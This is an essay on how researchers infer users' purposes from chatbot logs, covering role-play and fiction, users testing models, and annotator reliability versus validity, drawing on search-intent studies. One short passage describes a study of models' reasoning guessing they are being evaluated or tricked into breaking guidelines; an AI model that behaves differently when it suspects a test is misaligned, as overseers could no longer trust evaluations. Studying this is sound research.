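A classifier that reads a whole conversation can still misjudge the user's purpose if it assumes that she means everything she types. A novelist who pastes in a forged job application letter isn't looking for a job, and someone playing an adventure game might type "Let me past or I'll burn this gate down" with no wish to burn anything. Readers usually infer what people want by taking their statements, questions and requests as sincere. In fiction and role-play, some of the words are evidence of what a character wants, and the reader still has to infer what the user wants.

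### Pretending without deceiving

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compares a news report with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch. The reporter states that a group of officials rejected a proposal by President Nixon. By asserting this, she commits herself to its truth and to believing it, and she must be able to give evidence for it. The claim also shouldn't be too obvious to be worth stating. If she has no evidence, readers can fault her. Murdoch writes that a second lieutenant pottered in a garden outside Dublin in April 1916, thinking about ten days without horses. Her words have their ordinary meanings, but nobody can fault her for lacking evidence.

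Searle argues that Murdoch is pretending to make assertions. A man who pretends to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service is trying to deceive them. Novelists pretend without deceiving anyone, as a man does when he plays Nixon in a game of charades. They can do this because shared conventions suspend the usual commitments of assertion without changing what the words mean.

Searle treats fiction as a form of pretence. People can't pretend by accident, so in his view a text is fiction only if its author intended it to be. He concludes that "no textual property, syntactical or semantic" identifies a text as fiction. A real letter of application and a novelist's invented one could match word for word. Some philosophers reject the pretence account and hold that telling a story is its own speech act, such as inviting people to imagine something. Their accounts usually make fiction depend on the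 author's intention too, so a classifier still can't identify fiction by textual properties alone.

Searle separates the intention to write fiction from an author's ulterior motives. A reader who knows that a job application letter is fiction can conclude that its writer isn't applying for the job, but not whether she is writing for money, for fun or because she promised a friend.

In a chat, only part of what the user types may be pretence. One of the example messages in OpenAI's topic prompt is "Create a short story about a time-traveling astronaut". Someone who sends it is making a real request for a fictional story, so a classifier can take the request at face value. It can't do that with the threat from the player at the gate, because the threat is pretend.

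### The player and the character

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "frame" for people's understanding of what is going on in a situation. In *Frame Analysis* (1974), he describes how people model one activity on another while everyone involved understands the difference, as when children play at fighting. He calls this keying, and his examples include rehearsals and practice runs, which people do for different reasons than the real thing. He calls an activity a fabrication if some of those involved have a false idea of what is going on. A forged letter in a novel involves both, because one character uses it to deceive another while the novelist and her readers know it is made up.

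The psychologist Herbert Clark covers jokes, teasing and fiction together in *Using Language* (1996). In one of his examples, Margaret says to Ken, "I've always felt that about you", as if she had always thought he was cheap. On the surface she is making an assertion, but she is really teasing him. Clark calls this layering. The threat at the gate has two layers as well:

| Layer | Who is acting | Who is listening | What the speaker wants |
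|---|---|---|---|
| The story | A thief | A guard | To get into the city |
| The game | The person typing | The chatbot | To find out what happens next |

A label for the user's purpose should describe what the user wants from the role-play, but most of the transcript is the story itself. A classifier can't ignore the story, because the character and the user sometimes want the same thing. For example, a shy person who wants to learn to stand up to her boss might play a character who is learning to do that.

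### Five uses of make-believe

The first two messages in the next table are examples from the topic prompt that Chatterji and colleagues published, and the other three are invented. The labels are what the prompt's wording suggests, not classifier output.

| Use | Message | Purpose | Likely topic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning a story | "Create a short story about a time-traveling astronaut." | To have a story to read, share or sell | Writing fiction |
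| Playing a game | "You're the dungeon master; tell us about the mysterious cavern we encountered." | To have fun, probably with friends | Games and role-play |
| Rehearsing a real event | "Pretend you're interviewing me for a finance job at a museum." | To do well in the real interview | Games and role-play |
| Asking an expert persona | "You are an employment lawyer. Can my boss cut my hours?" | To learn about her own rights | Specific information |
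| Speaking through a character | "Pretend I'm Anna, whose husband won't talk to her. You're her best friend." | To get comfort or advice about her own marriage | Games and role-play |

The label for the astronaut story is accurate, but it would fit both a father who needs something to read at bedtime and a writer who plans to sell the story to a magazine. The players in the game may want nothing beyond the exchange itself. Their messages are hard to classify as Asking, Doing or Expressing. "I light a torch and go in" doesn't ask for anything, so it falls under Expressing according to the wording of the prompt, though the player obviously wants the chatbot to describe what is inside.

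A rehearsal contains many true statements. When a job applicant tells a pretend interviewer that she once managed a budget of two million pounds, she needs to get the figure right, because she will repeat it in the real interview. OpenAI's definition of games and role-play includes "simulations", so a classifier that follows it closely would count her preparation as games and role-play.

People who tell a chatbot to be a lawyer usually want a more expert answer, whether or not they get one. The question about working hours is serious, but the message opens the same way as "You are a Klingon", which begins one of OpenAI's examples of role-play. A classifier that gives too much weight to the opening could mislabel a legal question as role-play.

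A classifier could mistake the chatbot's pretend occupation for the user's. If a user asks the chatbot to act as an employment lawyer and answer a question about her own work hours, the words "employment lawyer" make the message sound like part of someone's job. OpenAI's prompt for classifying work activities guards against this by requiring direct evidence that "the user is themself trying to accomplish" the activity. The prompt that separates work from non-work has no such safeguard.

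The message about Anna is the hardest to label. The user may be talking about Anna's marriage because she finds that easier than talking about her own, but a novelist trying out a scene could send the same message.

### How taxonomies divide make-believe

OpenAI's topic labels separate these uses mainly by the form of the exchange. They put requests for a finished text under writing fiction, and exchanges the user wants to take part in under games and role-play. When the 24 topics are combined into seven groups, fiction falls under Writing with emails and translations, while games and role-play fall under Self-Expression with greetings and personal reflection. An applicant's request for a cover letter therefore counts as Writing, but rehearsing the interview for the same job may count as Self-Expression.

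A conversation can also move from fiction to role-play. Someone might ask for the astronaut story and then type "Now I'm the astronaut. What do I see?" The label then depends on which of the two messages OpenAI samples.

Classifying messages by work activity is no easier. Chatterji and colleagues had two annotators match messages to O*NET activities, and the annotators often disagreed. The researchers give the example of a request for a short story, which one annotator might label "Develop news, entertainment, or artistic content" and the other "Write material for artistic or commercial purposes", even though both understood the request. The two activities belong to different broader groups, so combining the detailed labels into those groups doesn't remove the disagreement.

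Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) divides the same material differently because its subject is emotional needs. The study began with about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts in April 2025. One classifier removed those whose main purpose was to create content, including stories. Another then identified "affective" conversations, meaning personal exchanges in which people had emotional or psychological needs. The researchers kept role-play only if the user had sent at least four messages, since they didn't regard shorter exchanges as meaningful interaction.

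Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) contains the prompts used to classify conversations. The classifier could assign any number of categories from counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic role-play, sexual role-play and "other". No category covered ordinary games, so the cavern game would presumably go under "other" and be left out of the results. An interview rehearsal might count as coaching or as "other". The applicant's cover letter would be excluded at the first step, because the prompt lists cover letters as content creation.

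### Why the published shares differ so much

Chatterji and colleagues found that games and role-play made up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages. Anthropic classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as affective. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all Claude conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

The pattern is very different on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers and other users to hundreds of models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) report in *State of AI* that role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed there. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, and a token is a piece of text, on average roughly three-quarters of an English word.

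| | ChatGPT | Claude | Open-weight models on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.4% | Under 0.5% | About 52% |
| What counts | Games, simulations and imaginative role-play | Companionship, plus romantic and sexual role-play | Role-playing games, adult content and creative dialogue |
| What the share divides up | Messages, one from each sampled conversation | Conversations | Tokens |
| Period | May 2024 to June 2025 | April 2025 | May to November 2025 |

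Part of the gap comes from differences between the products. On OpenRouter, programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's use, and role-play made up a very small share. For the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds. The same software labelled both, using the same unit, so definitions can't explain the difference. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open models for role-play partly because these models tend to have fewer content filters. That seems plausible, since Anthropic says it trains Claude to discourage romantic and sexual role-play.

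A chatbot's manner can also affect how much people use it socially. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* describes the field experiment on Agnes AI, in which the warm version raised later sessions by 49.4% for socialising and 12.2% for tasks. Both versions ran on the same underlying model. A low share of companionship use on one chatbot therefore can't show how much people want companionship from chatbots in general.

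The definitions differ as well. OpenRouter's category includes adult content, which made up 15.4% of its role-play tokens. Another 15.6% came under "Writers Resources", some of which might be help with stories, which OpenAI's scheme would count as writing fiction. Google's classification software assigned these labels to about 0.25% of prompts and responses, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. It read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, so if an app puts a long character description at the start, the software may label the description instead of the user's question. Most of the study's analyses also omit prompts that fit no category, which raises each category's share.

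Counting tokens increases the weight of long conversations. When a user sends a new message, the software normally sends the model the earlier conversation again, and all of it counts as input. If each exchange adds *t* tokens, a conversation with *n* exchanges uses:

*t* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *t* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

At 200 tokens per exchange, a conversation with five exchanges uses 3,000 tokens. One with 40 exchanges is eight times as long and uses 164,000 tokens, about 55 times as many. Suppose that four out of 1,000 conversations are games with 40 exchanges and the rest have five.

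| What the researcher counts | Games | Everything else | Games' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4 | 996 | 0.4% |
| User messages | 160 | 4,980 | 3.1% |
| Tokens | 656,000 | 2,988,000 | 18.0% |

In this invented example, changing only the unit of counting raises role-play's share from 0.4% to 18%. In real conversations, two things lower that share: some apps drop old messages to save money, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming requests routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens. But OpenAI's figure is close to a share of conversations, so much of the gap between 0.4% and 52% could still come from the difference in units.

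The 52% also covers only open-weight models, which processed about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, so role-play on those models made up roughly a sixth of the total. That figure could help a company plan its computing capacity, but it doesn't show much about how many people role-play, because a few heavy users can use a great many tokens.

Chatterji and colleagues found that companionship is rare on general chatbots, whereas a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article by Marc Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples from online articles and sites such as Reddit and Quora. People seem more likely to post about an AI that comforted them than about one that fixed a spreadsheet, and Chatterji and colleagues consider his sample unrepresentative. But their own figure depends on whether the classifier detects companionship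 when it takes the form of a game.

### Mistakes in both directions

Suppose two friends use a chatbot to improvise a play about a failing marriage, and one of them types "You never listen to me, and I've packed my bag." If they explained the play more than ten messages earlier, the explanation won't be in the text that OpenAI's classifier receives. The message looks like part of a real quarrel, so the classifier may well file it under relationships and personal reflection. Losing the explanation matters less for a fantasy game set in a cavern, because the torches and monsters make the fiction obvious. A system that reads the whole conversation, as Clio does to summarise it, has a better chance of recognising the play.

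The same error can affect research on users' opinions. A player whose character is leading a revolt might type that all taxes are theft and the king's granary should burn. Counting this as the user's political view would be like attributing a villain's speech to the actor. But some players give their characters their own opinions, so deleting all role-play from the study would lose some real views.

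The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real need as play. OpenAI's examples of games and role-play include "I want you to be my AI girlfriend." Someone might send that as a joke or because he is lonely. Anthropic's definition of companionship covers people who seek emotional connection with a character the AI plays, so it could include the lonely user. OpenAI's figures count him in the 0.4% for games and role-play. Chatterji and colleagues include that 0.4% when they describe social and emotional use as small, but readers can't separate him from users who role-play exploring caverns.

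A request for fiction can also hide a personal need. A widower might ask for a story in which an old man talks to his late wife once more. Anthropic's first filtering step would probably remove this conversation as content creation. To check whether its categories missed important conversations, Anthropic had Claude label a random sample of 116,015 for emotional significance. Of those Claude judged significant, 86% already belonged to at least one affective category. But the sample contained no content creation conversations, so the check couldn't have found the widower's request.

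Anthropic's labels also overlap in a way that is hard to interpret. Most conversations labelled romantic role-play were also labelled personal advice. Some of those users may have been rehearsing a difficult talk with a partner. Others may have been asking for ordinary advice that the classifier mislabelled as role-play. Anthropic suspects such mislabelling in one romantic role-play cluster, "navigate and optimize romantic relationship dynamics", and says its human checkers also struggled to separate the categories.

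These errors don't necessarily cancel out. When OpenAI compared its topic classifier with its annotators, the classifier labeled fewer messages as Self-Expression than they did, which suggests that the 0.4% estimate for games could be too low. But the comparison is weak evidence about games, because Self-Expression also includes greetings and personal reflection, and the sample was only 149 messages from WildChat. At ChatGPT's estimated rate, that many messages would contain less than one game on average.

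### Clues to pretence, and their limits

A text can contain good clues that it is fiction, although Searle denies that any feature of a text makes it fiction. Murdoch's opening reports a man's private thoughts, which a news reporter would have trouble finding out. In a chat, "Let's pretend" and "Once upon a time" are strong evidence of make-believe, and so are imaginary creatures such as dragons. Role-players often put their characters' actions between asterisks. But realistic fiction may have none of these features, and people also use asterisks for emphasis.

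It is easier to tell from such clues that a user is pretending than to tell why. In OpenAI's Klingon example, the user invites a discussion of the pros and cons of working with humans. She might be a *Star Trek* fan, she might want to complain in a funny way about her colleagues after a bad week, or she might just be testing how well a new model stays in character.

Removing the persona from a message sometimes helps to identify the user's purpose. "Can my boss cut my hours?" makes sense without the lawyer, and the user could act on the answer, which suggests that she wants information and is using the persona only to get it. The question about the cavern has no answer without the dungeon master, because the cavern exists only in the game. The method is less useful for another of OpenAI's role-play examples, in which a user suggests in French that they pretend to be astronauts and then asks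 how to land on Mars. The question makes sense without the game, but a child could be asking it for fun, to learn something, or both.

Users sometimes step out of the pretence. If the applicant types "Stop there. Was that answer too long?", she is probably rehearsing, and if she mentions that her interview is on Thursday, there is little doubt. But such messages may come after the one the classifier has to label, and many users have no reason to send them, since they can close the window when they have practised enough.

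Pronouns may be the best clue in the conversation about Anna. If the user begins with "her husband" and later slips into "my husband", she may well be talking about herself, although a novelist writing in Anna's voice will also type "my husband".

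## Testing and trying out the model

If someone tells a chatbot that it is a Klingon just to see how long it stays in character, she is sending a test message. Her request is more sincere than the thief's threat at the city gate, because she does want the model to play the part, but only so that she can judge how it responds.

People test chatbots in several ways. The examples in this table are invented.

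| Kind of test | Example | What the tester wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting or idle trial | "Hi" | What it is like to talk to a chatbot |
| Puzzle with a known answer | "How many times does the letter r appear in 'strawberry'?" | Whether the model gets it right |
| Comparison | "make this paragraph more formal", typed into two chatbots | Which one writes better |
| Probe of limits | A request that the tester expects the model to refuse | Where the model draws the line |
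| Developer's check | "Can I book an appointment for Tuesday?" | Whether her own booking software picks up the day |
| Automated script | A program that sends 500 exam questions | How many the model answers correctly |

None of these is a sure sign of a test. People type "Hi" out of politeness before they ask for something, and programs send chatbots plenty of real work.

Testing a model and using it also overlap. An office manager might paste the same report into two chatbots to decide which one her firm should pay for, then send the better version to her director. Choosing software is part of her job, so "work" would be the right label even if she used neither version.

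### Why a good test looks like an ordinary request

Testers usually want to know how a model will handle other people's requests, so they imitate those requests. If a tester adds "this is only a test", she learns how the model responds to requests that include that statement, which is seldom her goal.

Developers do this systematically. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2026) describes scripts that pair a request a user could send with the reply the developer expects. Because users phrase the same request differently, the developer can keep many phrasings of each one in a separate file, and the testing program sends them one by one. In one example, the script greets the chatbot, makes an appointment and says that it needs nothing more. The chatbot's log would look like a conversation with a customer making an appointment. The expected replies would show that this was a test, but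 the program doesn't send them to the chatbot.

Some tests are easier to spot because few people would need the answer, such as the number of letters in "strawberry". But a reader who looks only for such questions will miss the tests that most closely resemble ordinary use.

Hyk, McCormick and colleagues give the clearest evidence of this in *From Queries to Criteria* (2025). They built a chatbot that uses astronomy papers to answer questions and ran it for about four weeks on the Space Telescope Science Institute's messaging system. Thirty-five people sent it 368 queries. The researchers sorted the queries by type and interviewed 11 of the users.

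They labelled 7% of the queries as stress testing and 5% as questions about the bot's capabilities. A third were specific factual questions, such as which known spiral galaxy is the most massive. Yet nine of the 11 interviewees said they had asked about things they already knew. One had asked a question they knew their own recent paper could answer. Another knew that the bot's sources included April Fools' papers, one of them about the star Wolf 359, and wanted to see whether the bot would treat that paper as serious. A reader who didn't know about the joke could easily take a question about Wolf 359 for ordinary curiosity about a star.

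The nine out of 11 figure counts people, so it doesn't give the share of queries that were tests. The interviewees also weren't a random sample, because the researchers invited people who had sent the most queries or comments, and people whose answers from the bot had drawn the most thumbs up or thumbs down, some of whom had sent only a few queries. Everyone knew that the bot was new and under study, which probably encouraged testing. Still, 12% is very likely too low for this group, because a question whose answer the user already knows looks like any other factual question.

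Three interviewees described queries that came from real needs. One had been explaining a concept to a student and had already sent some references, then asked the bot the same thing to see if it could "do better than I do". That query was a test, but a good answer could also have helped the student.

### Where taxonomies put tests

OpenAI's list of 24 topics includes asking about the model, which covers questions like "What can you do?", but it has no topic for testing the model. A tester who wants a paragraph made more formal counts under editing, and one who types "Hi" counts under greetings and chitchat. Both labels describe the request accurately, but neither shows that it was a test, so the results can't show that testing is rare.

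Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, use a scheme that comes closer, with a "system_management" label for messages in which the user probes or directs the system. The label covers questions about the model's abilities, such as "can you access the internet?", as well as instructions to act as a customer service representative or use bullet points. Frequent use of the label might therefore reflect ordinary instructions rather than testing. The label could also miss users who test the model with a puzzle or a trial cover letter.

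*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 Bing Copilot users over six months and compared them with WildChat's users. One of its nine intents, "open-ended discovery", covers idle trials, since it includes chatting or playing with the chatbot out of curiosity, boredom or humour. Hicke and Tomlinson also classify each conversation by subject, and one subject is small talk and questions about the chatbot. However, their prompt reserves that label for conversations with no other subject, so a trick question about the French Revolution counts as history even if the user seems to be joking.

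*ProAgentBench*, by Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), has a category called "Functional Testing". The researchers recorded the screens of volunteers, mostly students, and had a model identify when the volunteers were using AI and what for. Only two of 7,222 events, or 0.03%, went into that category.

That figure is weak evidence that people rarely test AI. The category's name could refer to checks on a student's own software. If a student tested a chatbot by asking it something she already knew, the natural category would be "Knowledge Q&A", which accounted for 20% of the events. The researchers also dropped events shorter than three seconds, which could remove a very quick trial. But the volunteers were recording a month of everyday computer use, often with chatbots they probably knew well, so they may really have tested less than people who had just discovered a new model.

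### Who typed the public conversations

Researchers who study chatbot use often rely on two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and both came from places that attract people who want to try out a model. WildChat's conversations came from free chatbots on a site for people interested in AI models. LMSYS-Chat-1M has about a million conversations with 25 models, from up to 210,000 internet addresses. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that these conversations came from a demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models.

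In Chatbot Arena's best-known format, visitors see two models' answers to the same prompt and can vote for the better one. This makes comparison a likely purpose for any prompt there, even one that reads like a plain request for a cover letter. Someone who needs a cover letter can still get one, and may like having two to choose from.

The share of tests in either collection is unknown because neither came with statements from users about what they were doing. A few figures give indirect evidence of it.

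*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that exchanges of one message and one reply make up over 60% of WildChat and 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Someone having such a short exchange could be trying out the model or asking a quick question. In the healthcare experiment that gave patients a chatbot, the patients had medical questions, and an even larger share of their conversations ended after one reply.

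WildChat doesn't seem to have an unusual amount of idle chat. Hicke and Tomlinson found that, among people active on ten days or fewer, small talk and questions about the chatbot made up 2.4% of conversations in both WildChat and Bing Copilot. WildChat's mix of subjects and intents was also closer to that of Copilot's most active users than that of its occasional users. This suggests that many WildChat users were experienced people with demanding tasks, not just curious visitors. But experienced users also know how to write realistic tests, which the small-talk label wouldn't catch.

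Programs generated many of the messages in the larger release, WildChat-4.8M. Hicke and Tomlinson looked for templates, which they define as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. Templates account for 39% of the release, and nine of the ten most common appear mainly in bursts after September 2024.

Not all of these should be counted as tests. The most common template sets up a playful character for a chat group in the game Blockman Go. Another turns ideas into prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a third checks whether a text is a job description. These seem to come from people using free access to run their own software, so the messages are automated, but someone probably uses the output. Other templates are harder to judge. A program that asks the model to label names and concepts in financial texts could be processing documents for a business or measuring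 how well the model labels them.

Some researchers remove some of the test conversations from their data before analysing it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat, excludes those tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify and those the chatbot refused at once, and samples 100,000 of the rest. This is reasonable for a study of how conversations go wrong without anyone noticing, but it mainly removes obvious tests, such as attempts to get round a model's rules. Requests for realistic cover letters for jobs that don't exist stay in the sample, and readers have less reason to suspect them after the filtering.

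### When there is no task to complete

A user who is trying out a chatbot can also look like one who failed to get help from it. Hicke and Tomlinson had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. To check this, they each went through 300 WildChat conversations, labelling them without seeing GPT-4o-mini's judgements. They could skip conversations in other languages, which left 254 that both had labelled. The table shows how many conversations received each pair of labels, with the two labellers listed as A and B.

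| | B: not completed | B: partly completed | B: completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: not completed** | 15 | 7 | 51 |
| **A: partly completed** | 1 | 12 | 30 |
| **A: completed** | 1 | 7 | 130 |

A and B agreed on 157 conversations, or 62%, and kappa was only 0.25. In just over half of the 97 disagreements, A labelled the conversation "not completed" and B labelled it "completed". Most of these conversations had no concrete task. For example, a user typed "Hi", the chatbot asked what it could do, and the conversation ended. A could reasonably think that the chatbot had accomplished nothing, and B that it had answered the greeting adequately.

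The two may have understood these conversations the same way but lacked a label for them. If they had been able to choose "no task", and had both chosen it for all 51, they would have agreed on 82% of the conversations and kappa would have been about 0.70. This is a best case, because some of the 51 did have a task.

The model's labels had the same problem. Of the 98 conversations that the model labelled "not completed", B judged 77 to be complete. Hicke and Tomlinson drew equal numbers from each of the model's labels, so these conversations make up a much larger share of their sample than of WildChat. After correcting for that, they estimate that A would agree with the model on 72% of WildChat conversations and B on 81%. Bare greetings are therefore common among the conversations that the model labelled "not completed", but they may not be common in WildChat as a whole.

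Hicke and Tomlinson treat completion as a rough measure of how concrete the user's task was. This affects one of their main results, that frequent Copilot users complete more tasks. These users may get better help, or they may arrive with a clearer idea of what they want. Someone who types "Hi" to see what happens would lower the completion rate even if the chatbot made no mistakes.

### From WildChat to ordinary users

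OpenAI checked its classifiers on WildChat and then applied them to ChatGPT's users. The results of this kind of check apply to the second group only if the classifiers make similar errors on both groups' messages.

In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) measured how different such collections are. They trained a classifier to identify which collection an English conversation came from. They gave it only the user's messages and removed giveaways such as the placeholders that replace people's names. It distinguished WildChat from LMSYS-Chat-1M 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

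Next, they selected conversations so that the two collections matched in what users were trying to do, in topic, in how later messages followed earlier ones, and in length. The classifier was still right 74.9% of the time, so most of what distinguished the collections lay outside these categories. This doesn't show that one collection has more tests, since wording, dates and the users' backgrounds could all contribute. But it means a researcher can't make WildChat's messages typical of ChatGPT's by adjusting the mix of topics.

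The mix of topics alone can cause serious errors. Among people active on ten days or fewer, Hicke and Tomlinson's classifier labeled 21.6% of WildChat conversations as creative writing, compared with 3.5% of Bing Copilot conversations. Suppose these shares are right, and another classifier finds 90% of the creative writing in both sets but also gives that label to 5% of everything else. The table shows the results it would produce for 1,000 conversations from each.

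| | WildChat | Bing Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 216 | 35 |
| Correctly labelled as creative writing | 194 | 32 |
| Wrongly labelled as creative writing | 39 | 48 |
| Precision | 83% | 40% |
| Share the classifier would report | 23% | 8% |

A team that tested this classifier on WildChat would find a precision of 83% and a nearly correct estimate of the share of creative writing. On Copilot, most of the conversations it labeled as creative writing would be something else, and its estimate would be more than twice the true share. Both columns use the same invented error rates, so the difference comes entirely from how common creative writing is. The error rates will also change if ordinary users write differently within each topic.

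Users' tests of the model can also make the check overstate the classifier's accuracy on WildChat. Suppose a user pastes in an old job application to see what GPT-4 does with it. If an annotator and the classifier both conclude that he is applying for a job, the check counts their agreement as a success, even though both are wrong. If ordinary ChatGPT users test the model less often than WildChat users do, the classifier might make this mistake less often on their messages.

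### What gives a test away

Conversations from organised trials can be easy to recognise from their text. One of the seven collections that Suh and Chang studied consists of conversations that Anthropic paid people to have with its models, to train the models to be helpful and harmless. When the classifier had to choose among all seven collections, it recognised 86% of these conversations, its best result for any collection. Its average was 53%, and guessing would achieve 14%.

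These people tried out a model as their job and followed instructions, which may have made their messages similar. The classifier learned to recognise that particular collection, so it might do much worse on other tests, such as those by someone at home who has no instructions and can type anything.

Human readers also depend on what they know about testing. At least three readers labelled each of the astronomy queries that Hyk and colleagues coded independently. Their agreement across all query types, not just tests, was 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Some of the disagreement arose because the astronomers were better at recognising questions that astronomy hasn't settled, while the other readers knew more about the tricks people use to stress-test a model.

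Models sometimes guess that they are being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) looks at the reasoning models write before they answer and sorts it by what the model thinks the user is doing. In one example, the model guesses that the user wants to see whether it can produce a detailed explanation. In another, it guesses that the user is checking whether it can be tricked into breaking its guidelines. Some reasoning contains both guesses about the same request.

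These labels record the model's guess, which may be wrong. A novelist who asks how a poison works in order to write a murder scene could easily seem to be testing the model's limits. A usage classifier with no label for tests can't make that mistake, but it has to record some other purpose when someone really is testing the model with a question about poison.

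## Why agreement between readers does not prove they are right

If two annotators both decide that a novelist asking about poison is testing the model's limits, they agree but are both wrong. Their agreement is evidence of reliability, the extent to which different readers give the same text the same label. Validity is the extent to which the label matches what it is meant to measure, here the user's actual purpose. Researchers can measure reliability with only transcripts and annotators, but to measure validity they have to learn the purpose some other way, usually by asking the user.

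Two annotators who often disagree can't both be highly accurate, but two who often agree can both be wrong. Suppose they give yes-or-no labels to 100 messages and agree on 80. Exactly one of them is right about each of the other 20, so their average accuracy can be anywhere from 10%, if they are wrong about all 80, to 90%, if they are right about all 80.

Annotators tend to make the same mistakes because they read the same text and have similar ideas about what people use chatbots for. Instructions can make this worse. If a team tells its annotators to count every business letter as work, they will agree more often, but they will all mislabel a letter that a novelist made up for her plot.

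### Asking the people who searched

Researchers who study web search also want to know what users are trying to do, and some have asked them. In *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), Broder divided searches on the AltaVista search engine into three kinds. In a navigational search, the user wants to reach a particular site, as when someone types "compaq" to find the computer maker's home page. In an informational search, the user wants to read about something. In a transactional search, the user wants to do something on a site, such as shop or download a file.

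Broder estimated the share of each kind in two ways. A pop-up window asked users about the search they had just made, and 3,190 of them gave usable answers. He also reports a classification of 400 queries from AltaVista's log, based on their text. (Later papers often say 1,000, which was the size of the sample before he discarded some queries and stopped at 400.)

| Intent | Survey of users | Queries from the log |
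|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 24.5% | 20% |
| Informational | about 39% | 48% |
| Transactional | about 36% | 30% |

The survey is weak evidence for the log figures, even though the two columns are close. They describe different searches, and only about 10% of the users who saw the pop-up answered it. Sexual queries made up about 12% of the log before Broder removed them, but under 1% of the survey. Even if both columns had covered the same queries, the totals could be similar despite many wrong labels, because the errors could cancel out. Broder himself had little faith in the log figures, and called inferring intent from a query "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess".

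The survey also had problems, because Broder couldn't find a simple question that separated transactional searches from informational ones. He asked about shopping and downloads instead, then estimated the full transactional share from 200 queries and the users' own descriptions of what they were looking for. The informational share is the remainder.

To check individual labels, researchers need the searcher's label and an outsider's label for the same query. Sappelli, Verberne et al. (2012) collected searchers' labels in *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent*. Eleven of the researchers' colleagues, all academic scientists or PhD students, installed a browser plug-in that recorded their Google queries. From time to time they filled in a form about their queries from the previous 48 hours, leaving out any they wanted to keep private. They labelled 605 queries in all.

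Four members of the team then filled in the same form for the same queries, with at least two assessing each query. *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* (Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2013) compared the results. The table gives the average kappa between pairs of assessors, and between assessors and searchers.

| What the form asked | Assessors with each other | Assessors with searchers |
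|---|---|---|
| General topic | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Broder's three kinds of intent | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Form of the result, such as text, image or map | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| How much the source's trustworthiness matters | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Whether the search concerns a particular time | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Whether it concerns a particular place | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| One specific fact or general information | 0.26 | 0.05 |

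The clearest example is the labels for time. The assessors agreed moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.48), but their labels matched the searchers' own answers not much better than chance. A team with no access to the searchers would have seen only the agreement and might have trained a classifier on those labels. On Broder's categories, the assessors agreed only weakly with one another and hardly at all with the searchers. Verberne and colleagues conclude that agreement between assessors is a poor guide to validity.

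Much of the explanation is that searchers hadn't typed the relevant information. They said they wanted an image for 33 of the queries, but none of the 33 contained a word like "image" or "picture". One was just "photosynthesis". Two assessors who see only that word will probably both assume that the searcher wants to read about it. Similarly, searchers marked 90 queries as highly time-sensitive, but only two of those included a word to do with time. If the assessors were looking for such words, they would have wrongly agreed that the other 88 weren't time-sensitive.

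Topic and place did better, and both often appear in the words of a query. Sappelli and colleagues found 72 queries that named a place, such as a city or country, and location mattered a lot to the searcher in half of them. A place name is therefore a visible but imperfect clue for an assessor.

Searchers labelled 546 of the 605 queries informational, and kappa tends to be low when one label is so common. If searcher and assessor each called 90% of queries informational, and we ignore the other distinctions, a kappa of 0.09 would mean they agreed on about 84% of queries, compared with 82% by chance. The assessor would match most of the searcher's labels but do little better than chance at identifying the exceptions. Since informational queries dominate both comparisons, their frequency doesn't easily explain why the assessors agreed better with each other than with the searchers.

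Some of the disagreement may have arisen because people understood the form differently. The assessors belonged to the research team and had probably discussed what "high specificity" meant, whereas the searchers had a one-line explanation. An assessor could have understood what a searcher wanted and still chosen a different box. The 11 searchers also contributed very unequal numbers of queries, so one or two people's habits may have strongly affected the results.

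### When searchers' own labels look wrong

A comparison with searchers' answers is only as reliable as those answers. Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012) had reason to doubt the answers they collected for *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*. They paid two online workers to label each of 49,919 queries from the German portal T-Online. They then showed a survey link on the portal's results pages when someone entered one of those queries. The survey asked what the person was trying to find, and 549 people answered.

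The workers' labels exactly matched the searcher's for only 11% of the queries. Exact matching is a strict measure, because a query could have several of five labels (Broder's three, plus "commercial" and "local"). But the two groups also differed a great deal on single labels. Searchers called 35% of these queries navigational, while both workers did so for 68% and at least one did for 80%.

Some of the searchers' answers are hard to believe. Some people typed a web address such as "facebook.com" but didn't say they wanted a particular site. Others answered the open question at the end as if it were about their searches in general. Lewandowski and colleagues judged about three-quarters of the answers implausible on at least one of their criteria. When they ignored the open question, they still judged more than half implausible.

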